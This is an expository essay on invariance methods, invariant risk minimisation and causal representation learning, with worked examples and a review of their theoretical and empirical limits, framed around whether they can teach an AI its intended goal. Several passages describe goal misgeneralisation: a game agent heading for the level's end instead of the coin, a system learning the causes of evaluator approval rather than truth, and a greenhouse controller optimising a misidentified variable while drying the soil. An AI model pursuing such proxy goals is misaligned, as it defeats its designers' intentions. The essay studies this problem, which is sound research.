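# Can invariance and causal discovery teach an AI its intended goal when the causal variables are not observed?

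## Invariance and causal discovery, and the variables they take as given

Machine learning systems pick up whatever regularities hold in their training examples, including accidental ones. Invariance methods and causal discovery are two related families of techniques for steering a learner away from accidental regularities. Causal discovery infers from data which variables cause which others. Invariance methods compare data gathered under several sets of conditions and favour the relations that stay the same in all of them. Researchers first proved mathematical guarantees for both on the assumption that the learner receives a table whose columns are already the relevant causes and effects. Image classifiers receive pixels and language models receive tokens (short pieces of text), so the guarantees do not automatically apply to them.

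*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the hypothetical example of a neural network trained to tell cows from camels. Most of its training photographs show cows in green pastures and camels in deserts, so the network can keep its error low by labelling green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels. It then fails on an easy picture of a cow on a sandy beach. The landscape is a nuisance feature, meaning that its relation to the target (the quantity to predict, here the animal) changes from one set of conditions to another. A change between the data a system learned from and the data it meets later is called a distribution shift. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) mentions a real case, in which the accuracy of a system for detecting diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, depended on socio-economic factors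 in clinics in Thailand.

Mislabelling a cow is a plain error, but a system that acts can also go wrong with its skills intact. In goal misgeneralisation, a system stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal other than the intended one. The intended goal is what the designers want the system to pursue both in training and outside it. For instance, a game-playing agent that always found its coin at the far end of the level may have learned to head for the far end rather than for the coin. Goal misgeneralisation resembles the cow error because in both cases the training data let a wrong rule score about as well as the right one, so it is natural to try the remedy for misclassification on goal misgeneralisation too.

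### Graphs, interventions and environments

A causal graph has one node per variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. In an example that *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) takes from Judea Pearl, the season influences how long a farmer's sprinkler runs and how much it rains, and the sprinkler and rain determine how slippery the pavement is. Data collected without intervening often cannot show which way the arrows point, because a graph with arrows running backwards, from slippery pavement to rain, can fit the same data equally well.

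An intervention distinguishes the two graphs. It changes one variable from outside and leaves the other mechanisms as they were. Someone who notices that the sprinkler ran for ten minutes learns something about the season, and through the season about the rain. They learn nothing about either if they set the sprinkler to ten minutes themselves, because the intervention removes only the arrow from season to sprinkler while it lasts.

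The nodes of such a graph are causal variables, quantities in the world that one can change on their own and whose change alters other quantities. Minutes of watering is an example. When the garden is the subject of study, the brightness of a single pixel in a photograph of it is not a causal variable, because changing the pixel doesn't change how wet the pavement is.

An environment is a set of data gathered under one set of conditions, such as one country, one hospital or one experiment. Environments differ because of interventions or shifts. Researchers ordinarily discard the information about which environment each example came from. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that the handwritten digits behind MNIST, a standard image dataset, were originally collected from different writers under different conditions, and that the makers of MNIST shuffled them together so that training and test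 data would look the same.

### Why direct causes keep predicting

Suppose the farmer wants to predict how slippery the pavement is. For given minutes of sprinkling and a given amount of rain, the pavement is as slippery in March as in August, whether a timer or a person turned on the sprinkler. The season alone also predicts slipperiness, but only while the sprinkler keeps to its seasonal schedule. In general, the distribution of a target given all of its direct causes stays the same under interventions on anything except the target itself. Bing, Wahl and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance & Causal Representation Learning*, credit the economist Trygve Haavelmo with first stating this principle formally, in 1944.

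The proof follows almost directly from the definitions. In a structural causal model, each variable is a function of its direct causes and its own noise term, so the target's equation is Y = f(direct causes, noise). An intervention on another variable replaces that variable's equation and leaves the target's unchanged. The causes of Y may then take unusual values, but f still maps them to Y by the same rule. The qualifications matter because if the predictor leaves out a direct cause, the rule can seem to change whenever that cause does. An intervention on the target, such as laying a rougher pavement, really does change the rule.

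Haavelmo's principle goes from causes to invariance. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015; journal version 2016) reverses it, using invariance to search for causes. Its method, invariant causal prediction, takes every subset of the candidate variables, including the empty one, and tests whether regressing the target on that subset gives the same coefficients and the same distribution of residuals in all environments. It returns only the variables that belong to every subset that passes.

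The guarantee depends on taking the intersection. Several subsets may pass, and a subset that passes need not be causal. By Haavelmo's principle, the true set of direct causes should pass, and when it does, the intersection contains only direct causes. So if each test wrongly rejects a true invariance at most 5% of the time, then with probability at least 95% every variable in the output is a direct cause. The method does not require knowing which variables the interventions acted on, but the basic version assumes that none acted directly on the target and that no hidden variable influences both the target and its causes.

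Peters and colleagues apply the test to data from gene-knockout experiments. The activity of one gene, YMR321C, is clearly more variable when experimenters have knocked out other genes than when they have not, so the empty subset fails. The difference is no longer significant once the analysis accounts for the activity of a second gene, YPL273W, so the subset containing only YPL273W passes and that gene becomes a candidate cause.

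This guarantee only protects against false claims, so the method can satisfy it by naming no causes. That happens when there is a single environment, because there is nothing to compare and the empty subset passes. Finding all the causes requires more variation. In linear models with Gaussian noise, it is enough to have a separate experiment for each variable other than the target, setting that variable alone to a value different from its usual average.

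### A regression with one cause and one effect

Arjovsky and colleagues give a two-variable example in which everything can be worked out by hand:

- X1 is noise of variance s.
- Y is X1 plus fresh noise of variance s.
- X2 is Y plus fresh noise of variance 1.

X1 therefore causes Y, which causes X2. The learner sees X1 and X2 as separate columns and predicts Y from them by linear regression. Environments differ in the value of s. Arjovsky and colleagues use 10 and 20, but this example uses 1 and 4 because they give simpler fractions in the same formulas.

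| Predict Y from | Coefficients, s = 1 | Coefficients, s = 4 | Mean squared error, s = 1 | Mean squared error, s = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 alone | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| X2 alone | 2/3 | 8/9 | 2/3 | 8/9 |
| X1 and X2 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/5, 4/5 | 1/2 | 4/5 |

Only the coefficient from regressing Y on X1 alone stays the same when s changes. Regressing on X2 alone gives 2s/(2s + 1), which depends on s. When the regression uses both, X1 and X2 act as two noisy readings of Y, with noise variances s and 1. The best average weights each reading by the inverse of its noise variance, which gives a coefficient of 1/(s + 1) on the cause, X1, and s/(s + 1) on the effect, X2. The regression therefore puts more weight on the effect as s increases.

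An ordinary learner goes wrong because using X2 reduces its error in both environments. When s = 4, the error falls from 4 to 4/5. A learner that pools equal amounts of data from the two environments gives X1 a weight of 2/7 and X2 a weight of 5/7. Arjovsky and colleagues want a good predictor to withstand interventions such as someone setting X2 to a million from outside. This intervention doesn't change Y, but it makes the pooled rule miss Y by roughly 700,000, while the rule "predict X1" stays exactly as accurate as before.

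Invariant causal prediction does not find that rule here. The noise in Y changes between environments, so the error left after a regression on X1 has variance 1 in one environment and 4 in the other, and the test rejects X1. Arjovsky and colleagues use a weaker condition. They require the best prediction of Y from the chosen features to agree across environments, but let the spread around that prediction vary. Invariance in either sense means that the relation between a set of features and the target is the same in every environment, though the two senses differ in how much of the relation has to match. An invariance remedy is any training method that rewards reliance on features with this property.

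The older procedure works as intended if the noise in Y stays at variance 1 and only the variance of X1 changes, from 1 to 4. The empty subset fails because the variance of Y rises from 2 to 5. X2 alone fails because its coefficient changes from 2/3 to 5/6. X1 alone passes. X1 and X2 together also pass, with weights of 1/2 each in both settings, even though X2 is an effect of Y, because the link from Y to X2 is unchanged. The two accepted subsets share only X1, so the procedure correctly returns X1. If only the noise in X2 had changed instead, the empty subset would have passed and the procedure would have returned no variables.

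### What the guarantees cover when the columns are right

Bing and colleagues later proved a stronger result that does not need linear relations. They assume that the target causes none of the inputs, and they consider every intervention that sets all the inputs to chosen values, however extreme. The true mechanism behind the target is then the only function that minimizes the worst-case squared error over those interventions. Any other function differs from the mechanism at some point, and an intervention that sets the inputs to that point reveals the difference.

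*On the Identifiability of Causal Graphs with the Invariance Principle* (Montagna, 2025) proves that a base environment and two others can be enough to recover the whole causal graph, rather than only the causes of one target. This holds for any number of variables, even if the mechanisms are nonlinear. The proof requires Gaussian noise, invertible mechanisms, no hidden common causes and a change in the variance of every noise term, along with technical conditions that exclude coincidences. In experiments, the method recovers the causal order of linear models with up to 50 variables, but the tests on nonlinear models stop at five because the method scales poorly.

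Computation is also an obstacle. Thirty candidate variables have about a billion subsets, and *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (Gu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) shows that a general shortcut for searching them is unlikely to exist. Even deciding whether two environments share any non-trivial invariant linear predictor is NP-hard. Nobody knows an algorithm for NP-hard problems whose running time stays manageable as the problem grows, and most researchers expect that there is none. This result applies to the worst case, and the paper also offers a method that runs efficiently under extra structural assumptions.

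They also note that invariance can discard useful information. Suppose that 95% of the cows stand on grass in one environment and 70% in another. An invariant classifier ignores the background, which helps if the next environment reverses the pattern but may hurt if most cows there still stand on grass.

### When the learner receives a scramble

Suppose the learner in the two-variable example observes A = X1 + X2 and B = X1 − X2 instead of X1 and X2 themselves. The new columns contain the same information. But as s goes from 1 to 4, the coefficient on A alone moves from 1/2 to 4/7, the coefficient on B alone moves from −1/2 to −4/5, and the joint coefficients move from (1/2, 0) to (1/2, −3/10). A search through subsets of columns finds nothing stable, because neither column is the cause of Y. The stable predictor is still X1, but the learner has to construct it as (A + B)/2. Arjovsky and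 colleagues had scrambled inputs like these in mind when they designed invariant risk minimisation, a training method that looks for such constructed features.

X1 and X2 are now latent variables, which means they influence the data but are not recorded in it. The mixing function is the unknown process that turns latent variables into the data the learner receives. *From Statistical to Causal Learning*, a survey of the field, describes it as a map from a few latent variables to many measurements that never sends two different states of the world to the same measurements. The mixing function is a two-by-two matrix for A and B, but for a photograph it includes the lighting, the viewpoint and the lens, and nobody can write it down.

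Schölkopf and colleagues observe that most work on causality starts with the causal variables already given. Causal representation learning tries to recover the latent causal variables, and the relations among them, from raw observations. Whether it can succeed depends on identifiability, which means that the data, under stated assumptions, fit only one answer, apart from some harmless ambiguities. Bing and colleagues count order and scale among these ambiguities, so a method can report a coin's position in inches instead of centimetres, or after its colour instead of before it. Reporting A and B is not harmless, because a change to X1 alone would change both.

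Whether a method can learn causal variables from raw data depends heavily on its assumptions. In *Weakly supervised causal representation learning*, Brehmer, Lippe and colleagues (2022) state that learning causal variables and a causal model from pixels is impossible with observational data alone. They prove that it is possible, under mild assumptions, when the data come in pairs from before and after random interventions, even if the interventions are unknown.

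### Three questions

Whether an invariance method or causal discovery would teach an AI its intended goal depends on whether anyone has found the causal variables, whether the training data cover enough situations, and whether the target is the intended goal.

The pair A and B illustrates the problem of finding the variables. A method may recover the variables by itself, the designers may supply them in a table, or another model may name them. If the designers or another model provided the variables, the method's success is no evidence that it could have found them alone.

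Coverage is a separate problem. Data can test an invariance only within their support, the range of situations that occur in training. If every cow in every environment stands on grass, then grass is as invariant as horns, and ten times as many similar photographs will not help. It helps to add a distinguishing situation, in which the intended goal and a rival goal require different behaviour, such as a level with the coin in the middle and the far end empty.

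Every theorem above takes the target Y as given, and invariant causal prediction looks for the causes of whichever variable is labelled Y. Suppose a system is trained to answer questions, and its reward is set by an evaluator, who may be a person or a program. Y is then the evaluator's approval, which may depend on what the evaluator believes as well as on whether the answer is true. Even a method that recovered the causes of Y perfectly, in every conceivable environment, would still have recovered the causes of approval.

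## Coloured digits: invariant risk minimisation on raw pixels

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) trains a network to construct features that support the same prediction rule in every training environment. Arjovsky and colleagues' best-known test of it used images of handwritten digits. They gave the network the pixels and did not specify any causal variables, but they labelled each image with its environment.

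### One classifier for every environment

IRM treats a predictor as two parts in sequence. A feature extractor, Φ, turns the raw input into features, and a classifier, w, turns the features into a prediction. Write R_e(w∘Φ) for the average error, or risk, of the whole predictor in environment e. Ordinary training, which the literature calls empirical risk minimisation, chooses Φ and w to make the total risk over the training environments as small as possible. IRM adds a condition:

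minimise Σ_e R_e(w∘Φ) over Φ and w,

provided that w ∈ argmin_v R_e(v∘Φ) in every training environment e.

The condition means that no other classifier v would do better than w on the same features in any of the environments. Suppose we freeze Φ and retrain only the classifier, separately in each environment. If Φ passes on only the animal's shape, we get the same classifier every time. If Φ also passes on the background, a classifier retrained where 90% of cows stand on grass will rely on grass more than one retrained where 80% do. No single w is then best in both environments, so Φ doesn't meet the condition.

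Solving this problem exactly is impractical, because every small change to Φ would mean finding the best classifier in each environment all over again. Arjovsky and colleagues use an approximation called IRMv1. They start from the observation that Φ and w are partly redundant, since doubling the features and halving the classifier's weights leaves every prediction the same. They therefore fix w at the number 1, let Φ output the prediction itself, and replace the condition with a penalty:

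minimise Σ_e [ R_e(Φ) + λ · ‖∇_w R_e(w·Φ)‖² ] over Φ, with the gradient evaluated at w = 1.

The gradient measures how fast the risk in environment e would change if someone scaled all the predictions up or down slightly. It is zero when the current scale is the best one for that environment. The number λ sets the weight of the penalty relative to ordinary error.

### Two training sets and a reversed test

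Arjovsky and colleagues built the dataset, Coloured MNIST, from the grey images of MNIST:

- Each image gets a provisional label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
- A random 25% of the labels then flip, which gives the final label.
- The image gets a colour, red for label 1 and green for label 0, but with some exceptions. Colour agrees with the final label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and only 10% in the test environment.

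Shape therefore influences the label, and the label influences the colour, just as X1 influences Y and Y influences X2 in the earlier regression example. Accuracies are averages over ten runs, except those in the last two rows, which are theoretical values.

| Predictor | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
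| Best possible shape-only rule | 75% | 75% |
| Random guessing | 50% | 50% |

The noise rates explain why ordinary training produces a network that relies mostly on colour. Averaged over the training environments, shape agrees with the label 75% of the time and colour 85%. Where colour agrees with the label 90% of the time, colour is right and shape wrong on 22.5% of images (0.9 × 0.25), while the opposite happens on 7.5% (0.1 × 0.75). Where colour agrees 80% of the time, the figures are 20% and 15%. Following colour whenever the two conflict therefore gives the highest expected training accuracy for any rule based on shape and colour, 85%, but only 10% accuracy in the test environment. The trained network scored 17.1% there, which means that it sometimes followed shape. Its training accuracy was above 85%, so it had probably memorised some of the training images.

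*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) uses a simplified version that shows how the penalty changes this. Shape, colour and label are each +1 or −1, and the risk is half the squared error. The rule "predict k times the colour" has a gradient of k² − k·m at w = 1, where m is the average product of colour and label, which is 0.6 in the environment with 80% agreement and 0.8 in the one with 90%. Fitting this rule to the pooled data gives k = 0.7, with gradients of +0.07 and −0.07 in the two environments. These cancel when the data are pooled, but IRMv1 squares each gradient before adding, so they no longer cancel. The rule "predict 0.5 times the shape" has a gradient of zero in both environments, because shape agrees with the label equally often in both.

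The penalty weight λ must also be large. The colour rule has a total risk of 0.51 over the two environments, compared with 0.75 for the shape rule, while the colour rule's squared gradients add up to only 0.0098. So λ must exceed about 25 before this colour rule scores worse than the shape rule.

Kamath and colleagues know of no principled way to choose λ, and they point out that the original experiment used the test environment to help choose it. Arjovsky and colleagues tried random settings for IRMv1 and kept the network whose lowest accuracy across all three environments was highest, but they set the ordinary network's options arbitrarily. IRMv1 had therefore already received some feedback from the reversed colours when it scored 66.9%. When Kamath and colleagues reran the comparison with random settings for both methods and a squared-error loss, IRMv1 still had clearly lower test error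 than ordinary training. But choosing the IRMv1 network by its training objective alone would have given one that did worse on the test than always predicting 0.

The designers also supplied the division into environments, and they made the environments differ in the relation they wanted the network to ignore. If colour had agreed with the label 85% of the time in both training sets, the rule "predict 0.7 times the colour" would have had a zero gradient in both, and IRM would not have penalised it. Arjovsky and colleagues say that splitting a dataset arbitrarily is not a way to create environments. Two random halves follow the same distribution, so comparing them gives no information about invariance, and splitting on an arbitrary variable can create new accidental correlations or destroy the invariance being sought. In Coloured MNIST the network did find shape among the pixels by itself,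 but only after people who knew that colour was the nuisance had varied its correlation with the label.

### Counting nuisance dimensions

Coloured MNIST has one nuisance feature, whereas a photograph has a great many. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, work out how many environments IRM needs as the number grows. In their model the label y is +1 or −1, and the data contain two groups of latent features:

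- The invariant features follow a normal distribution with mean y·μ_c and variance σ_c², the same in every environment.
- The nuisance features follow a normal distribution with mean y·μ_e and variance σ_e², both of which depend on the environment e.

The learner's input is x = f(invariant features, nuisance features), where f is the mixing function. It has unlimited data, and each example is labelled with its environment. Let E be the number of training environments and d the number of nuisance dimensions.

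Suppose first that f and the feature extractor are both linear. If E is greater than d, then, coincidences aside, every extractor that meets the IRM condition with a non-zero classifier uses none of the nuisance features. If E is at most d and the nuisance means are linearly independent, some extractor that uses nuisance features also meets the condition and has lower risk than the best invariant predictor. IRM minimises risk among the extractors that meet the condition, so it selects one that uses nuisance features.

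IRM can mistake a nuisance feature for an invariant one. Suppose two nuisance features, grass and sunshine, each have variance 1. Their means are 2y and y in one country and y and 2y in another, where y is the label. Neither feature has the same relation to the label in both countries, but their sum does, with mean 3y and variance 2 in each, so IRM accepts the sum as invariant. In a third country where both means are −2y, the sum predicts the wrong animal.

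The general count works the same way. For a normally distributed feature, the best weight is twice its mean (for y = +1) divided by its variance. A combination p of nuisance features therefore passes if (p·μ_e)/σ_e² is the same in every environment. With E environments and d nuisance dimensions, this gives E − 1 linear equations in d unknowns, so d − E + 1 independent combinations pass. For example, 3 environments and 10 nuisance dimensions give 2 equations, and an 8-dimensional set of nuisance combinations still looks invariant. Each additional environment removes one dimension, so removing them all takes 11 environments.

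Arjovsky and colleagues had proved a guarantee for linear IRM that requires roughly D − r + D/r sufficiently different environments, where D is the number of observed dimensions and r is the number the extractor keeps. With one invariant and ten nuisance features, D = 11 and r = 1, so the guarantee requires about 21 environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues give a lower count and show that it can't be reduced further in their model. They also show that, with too few environments, a predictor that uses only nuisance features can satisfy the IRM condition and still make fewer errors than the ideal invariant predictor in every environment where the nuisance signal is strong enough.

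### A predictor that changes its rule outside the training data

Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that training a nonlinear network on many environments does not guarantee that it will stop relying on spurious correlations. They construct a predictor that almost satisfies the penalised objective but fails badly outside the training environments.

When d is large, nearly all draws from a d-dimensional normal distribution with variance 1 lie at a distance of about √d from its mean. The construction therefore places a ball of radius slightly larger than √d around each mean of the nuisance features in training, with one ball per environment and label. These balls contain almost all the training data. The extractor outputs only the invariant features when an input falls inside a ball, and all features when it falls outside every ball. The classifier uses the weights that ordinary training would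 choose.

On nearly every training example, this predictor agrees exactly with the ideal invariant one. The exceptions lie outside the balls, where it uses the nuisance features and has lower risk. If the radius is √(2d), where d is the number of nuisance dimensions, the exceptions are at most a fraction exp(−d/8) of the data. For 100 dimensions, that is about 4 examples in a million. The gradient penalty shrinks with the square of this fraction. For 10 dimensions the bound is 29%, which is too loose to be useful, so the argument works only when there are many nuisance features, as in images.

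In a new environment whose nuisance means lie well outside the balls, almost every input triggers the other branch, and the predictor behaves as if it had been trained without IRM. If the nuisance correlations have also reversed strongly enough, its error rate exceeds 97.5% minus a term that shrinks to zero as the new environment moves further away. This bound assumes that the classifier from ordinary training works reasonably well in each training environment, as is usually the case when people want IRM.

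The theorem shows that such a predictor exists, but not that gradient descent would find it, and the network trained on Coloured MNIST did not behave like this. A rule with balls around the training data is also an odd thing for a network to learn. But the theorem does rule out a general guarantee that training will produce the ideal predictor, because both predictors score almost the same on the training objective. Rosenfeld and colleagues calculate that it would take exponentially many samples to tell them apart. Environments that covered the whole space of nuisance features would solve this problem, but Rosenfeld and colleagues expect ordinary training to do as well in that case.

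### Zero penalty without invariance

These results concern having too few environments, or the gaps between them. Kamath and colleagues found a problem with the penalty itself that remains even with unlimited data and any number of similar environments. They keep the simplified version, in which shape and colour are each ±1, but let shape agree with the label 90% of the time. Colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 75% in the other and 10% in the test. Shape is now the stronger signal in both training environments, so this problem should be easier than the original.

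| Predictor | Risk, colour agreement 80% | Risk, colour agreement 75% | Risk, colour agreement 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Exact IRM | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Lowest risk with zero IRMv1 penalty | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The predictor with zero penalty relies on colour more than ordinary training does. The penalty misses this because it only checks whether scaling all predictions by a common factor would help. When shape and colour agree, the predictor outputs ±0.956, and when they conflict it outputs ±0.294 in the direction of shape. The correct averages are 0.946 and 0.385 in the environment with 80% colour agreement, and 0.929 and 0.5 in the 75% environment. In both environments, the outputs are too large when shape and colour agree and too small when they conflict, and the two errors cancel in the gradient. True invariance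 would require the average label for each output value to match across environments, and here it doesn't.

Adding environments does not fix this as long as colour agreement stays above 72% in all of them. Exact IRM, by contrast, needs only two different environments here to rule out every predictor that uses colour. The problem was less severe in real networks trained on Coloured MNIST images with the new noise rates, where IRMv1 had about the same test error as ordinary training.

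*Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* (2022) responds by combining the IRMv1 penalty with V-REx, a penalty on the variance of the risks across environments. Judging by the table, this helps because the misleading predictor has risks of 0.15 and 0.17, while the invariant one has 0.18 in both environments. However, requiring equal risk is stricter than requiring invariance. In the regression example, the correct rule's error rose with the noise in the target, and V-REx would penalise the rule for that. Rosenfeld and colleagues also extend their theorems to penalties on the variance of risks.

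### Recovering the latent variables first

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization*, give up the penalty and try to recover the latent variables before choosing among them. Their method has three steps:

1. Train a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each input into a few numbers and reconstructs the input from them. During training it also receives the label and the environment index.
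2. Test pairs of the recovered variables to find the causes of the label. Two causes of the same effect become more dependent once the effect is known. If the pavement is slippery and it hasn't rained, the sprinkler has probably been on.
3. Train a classifier on the causes alone.

With unlimited data, the resulting predictor is provably optimal in every environment, including unseen ones, even if the mixing function is nonlinear. The proof assumes that the mixing function is reversible and the same in every environment, that there are no hidden common causes, and that the environment affects the label only through the label's causes, apart from changing the amount of noise. It also assumes that the distribution of the latent variables, given the label and the environment, belongs to an exponential family (a broad class that includes the normal distribution) with at least two parameters per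 variable. These parameters must vary enough across combinations of label and environment.

That last requirement again sets a minimum number of environments. One invariant and ten nuisance features have at least 22 parameters in total, and the theorem requires one more combination of label and environment than there are parameters. With a two-valued label, 23 combinations require at least 12 environments, one more than the linear result above requires.

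In a synthetic test, Lu and colleagues passed one cause and one effect of the target through a random neural network to produce ten observed columns. The effect's noise level was 0.2 or 2 in training and 100 in the test. The mean squared error in the test was 221 for ordinary training, 150 for IRMv1 and 28 for the new method. Swapping in a standard autoencoder, which has no identifiability guarantee, raised the new method's error to 1,175, so identifying the latent variables matters. But an error of 28 is still poor, because the target has a variance of 1 in every environment and always predicting its average would have given an error of 1. The theorem assumes unlimited data and a perfectly trained model, and most test inputs here lie far outside the support of the training data. When the mixing was linear, ordinary training and IRM both had test errors of 0.00, against 1.01 for the new method.

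### Benchmarks that nobody built around a known nuisance

Domain generalisation is the task of predicting well in an environment that contributed no training data. In 2020 Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz, who also co-wrote the IRM paper, compared many methods for it on image datasets. According to Kamath and colleagues, they found that ordinary training matched the state of the art when it used current networks and data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images, such as cropped or recoloured ones.

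Four years later, *A Causal Inspired Early-Branching Structure for Domain Generalization* (2024) reported similar results on WILDS, a collection of datasets with shifts from real applications. Most of the existing methods it compared, including IRM, performed about as well as ordinary training. The paper's own method, also based on causal reasoning, improved on ordinary training on almost all of the datasets.

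Arjovsky and colleagues had already suggested why ordinary training might be hard to beat on images. People usually label a photograph by looking at it, so the pixels cause the label. If the annotators apply the same rule everywhere, the relation between the whole image and its label is stable, and ordinary training has a good chance of learning it. In Coloured MNIST, by contrast, the experimenters added the colours after fixing the labels. On this account, invariance methods should help most where the label comes from somewhere other than the input, such as when a system has to predict a biopsy result from an X-ray.

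### When the columns already have names

Poor results on images could still be due to hidden causal variables. *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) reports a comparison that largely rules out this explanation. Nastl and Hardt used 16 prediction tasks on tables whose columns are meaningful quantities such as age, education and smoking. For each task, they sorted the columns by hand, drawing on published research, government sources and advice from a medical practitioner.

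In the diabetes task, for example, Nastl and Hardt classed sex, education, marital status and former smoking as causal. They classed obesity, diet and exercise as "arguably causal", because diabetes also affects them, and high blood pressure and heart disease as anti-causal, meaning they are effects of diabetes. The environments were groups of people of different races, and most of the divisions into environments came from TableShift, an existing benchmark. Nastl and Hardt then trained a range of models on each set of columns and tested them in a held-out environment.

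In all 16 tasks, models that used every column were more accurate than models that used only the causal columns, both in the training environments and in the new one. Within error bars, they also lost no more accuracy than the causal models did in the new environment. Adding effects of the target to the causal columns improved accuracy in the new environment, although in theory a model should avoid relying on effects. Eight tasks had enough training environments to run IRM and similar methods, which typically did no better than standard models restricted to the causal or arguably causal columns. Invariant causal prediction and other discovery algorithms did not find better sets of causes than those chosen by hand.

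Hidden variables therefore cannot be the only obstacle, but they remain one. The theorem requires all the direct causes of the target, and the tables contain only those that somebody recorded. In the task of predicting deaths in hospital, Nastl and Hardt were confident about 5 causal columns out of 7,491. In *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) re-examined three of the tasks with the largest gaps. They found that many of the columns classed as causal had the least stable relation to the target, including place of birth and race in the income task, while many non-causal columns barely shifted. They conclude that the unstable causal columns were either misclassified or confounded by unrecorded variables, and that the comparison therefore shows a failure of the theory's assumptions rather than its prediction. Nastl and Hardt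 largely agree about the theory but object that its assumptions are unrealistic for this kind of data, and their results held up when they reclassified single columns.

The size of the shift also matters. Machlanski and colleagues simulate a target that depends on a stable feature x and on other features r whose influence has strength s. A one-dimensional version is y = x + s·r + noise, where x, r and the noise all have variance 1. (Strictly, r is a cause with a changing effect, since it appears in the formula for y, but the arithmetic is the same for any feature whose relation to the target changes.) A model trained on both features at s = 1 learns to predict x + r. Its squared error in a new environment is 1 + (1 − s)², against 1 + s² for a model that uses only x. If s stays at 1, the errors are 1 and 2, so the full model is better. If s flips to −1, they are 5 and 2. The model that uses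 only x is better only when s falls below half its training value. Coloured MNIST flips the unstable relation almost completely. Such relations change far less in Nastl and Hardt's tables, and their own simulations also needed a strong shift before causal features predicted better.

Such shifts occur when somebody intervenes. *Can predictive models be used for causal inference?* (2023) includes a case study of models trained on observational data to predict lung cancer. A model with all the features was slightly more accurate than one restricted on causal grounds when tested on another observational study, but it was less accurate on data from a randomised trial. The restricted model left out a collider, a common effect of other variables in the study, which had biased the estimated effect of smoking. The researchers had to know the causal graph to leave it out.

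## Two hidden causes behind an unknown mixing function

The tables that Nastl and Hardt used departed from the theory: some causes were missing, and most of the shifts were mild. Bing and colleagues study an idealised case with neither problem. The learner has unlimited data, training always finds the best possible predictor, and the environments include every intervention on the hidden causes, at any strength. They prove that the learner can then predict the target as well as possible in every environment without recovering the causes.

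### What perfect prediction determines

The latent variables are Z1 to Zd, the mixing function is g and the target is Y. The learner observes Y and X = g(Z). Y equals f(Z) plus noise and does not influence any latent variable. Interventions set latent variables to fixed values, but nobody intervenes on Y. The mixing function g is the same in every environment.

Suppose a greenhouse has a camera. Z1 is the heater's power, Z2 is the soil's moisture, and Y is the electricity use, all measured as deviations from their usual values in convenient units. Only the heater affects electricity use, so Y = Z1 + noise. X is a photograph from which one could in principle work out both Z1 and Z2.

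The learner has an encoder, which turns the photograph into two stored values, and a predictor, which turns those values into a prediction of Y. We call the two steps together h. Bing and colleagues first prove that f∘g⁻¹ is the only h that minimises the worst-case squared error over all interventions. This function recovers the true latent variables from the photograph and applies the true mechanism to them. The earlier proof for observed variables carries over because interventions on the latent variables can produce every photograph possible in the greenhouse. The result doesn't constrain h on any other photographs.

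However, h can be right when the encoder is wrong. Let Ψ be any invertible map from pairs of numbers to pairs of numbers. Then

f∘g⁻¹ = (f∘Ψ⁻¹) ∘ (Ψ∘g⁻¹).

The right-hand side describes a learner whose encoder stores Ψ(Z) instead of Z, and whose predictor undoes Ψ before applying f. It makes the same prediction as the learner that stores Z for every photograph in every environment, so prediction error cannot distinguish the two. This is the whole proof of Bing and colleagues' first theorem, that the robust prediction problem does not identify the latent variables, even up to order and scale.

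The second theorem shows that many nonlinear maps Ψ of the latent space go undetected even when f is linear and the learner's predictor has to be linear too. The linearity requirement rules out a Ψ only if it would force the predictor to be nonlinear. When Y depends only on Z1, the predictor needs only the first stored value, so the second can be anything, as long as the pair still determines Z1 and Z2. When Y depends on a weighted sum of the latent variables, the same argument applies after rotating the axes so that this sum comes first. With ten latent variables, a linear mechanism fixes one direction and leaves the other nine free.

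Bing and colleagues suggest studying linear mixing functions next, but note that linearity alone would not solve the problem. In the greenhouse, a linear encoder could store Z1 and Z2 + Z1, and a linear predictor would still work. Bing and colleagues are therefore also looking at constraints such as sparsity.

Unlimited interventions don't settle the matter, partly because the learner uses them only to test its predictions of Y, and partly because the interventions in the proof about h set all the latent variables at once. Complete settings of Z1 and Z2 correspond one-to-one with complete settings of the stored values, so a collection that contains every complete setting looks the same in both descriptions, however extreme the settings are.

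### A goal stated in a stored variable

Suppose the encoder stores W1 = Z1 and W2 = Z2 + Z1². The predictor uses only W1, so its predictions of electricity use are as accurate as possible in every situation. The table shows what happens to the real and stored values under four conditions.

| Condition | Heater, soil moisture (Z1, Z2) | Stored values (W1, W2) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 1, 2 | 1, 3 |
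| Heater raised to 2, soil left alone | 2, 2 | 2, 6 |
| W1 raised to 2, W2 held at 3 | 2, −1 | 2, 3 |
| Heater raised to 3, soil allowed to dry to −4 | 3, −4 | 3, 5 |

Suppose the designers want to keep the soil moist. They examine the encoder, conclude that W2 measures moisture, and tell a controller to hold W2 at 3. Their conclusion may be well supported, since W2 equals the moisture exactly while the heater stays at its usual setting and differs from it by only 0.01 when Z1 is 0.1. But if the controller raises the heater from 1 to 2, it has to let the moisture fall from 2 to −1 to keep W2 at 3. The moisture falls because the controller withholds water to offset the heater's effect on W2; the heat itself doesn't dry the soil in this example.

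An instruction to increase W2 has a worse result. The controller can turn the heater up to 3 and let the soil dry to −4, which raises W2 from 3 to 5. It would control the greenhouse competently and model electricity use flawlessly, but it would be pursuing the wrong quantity.

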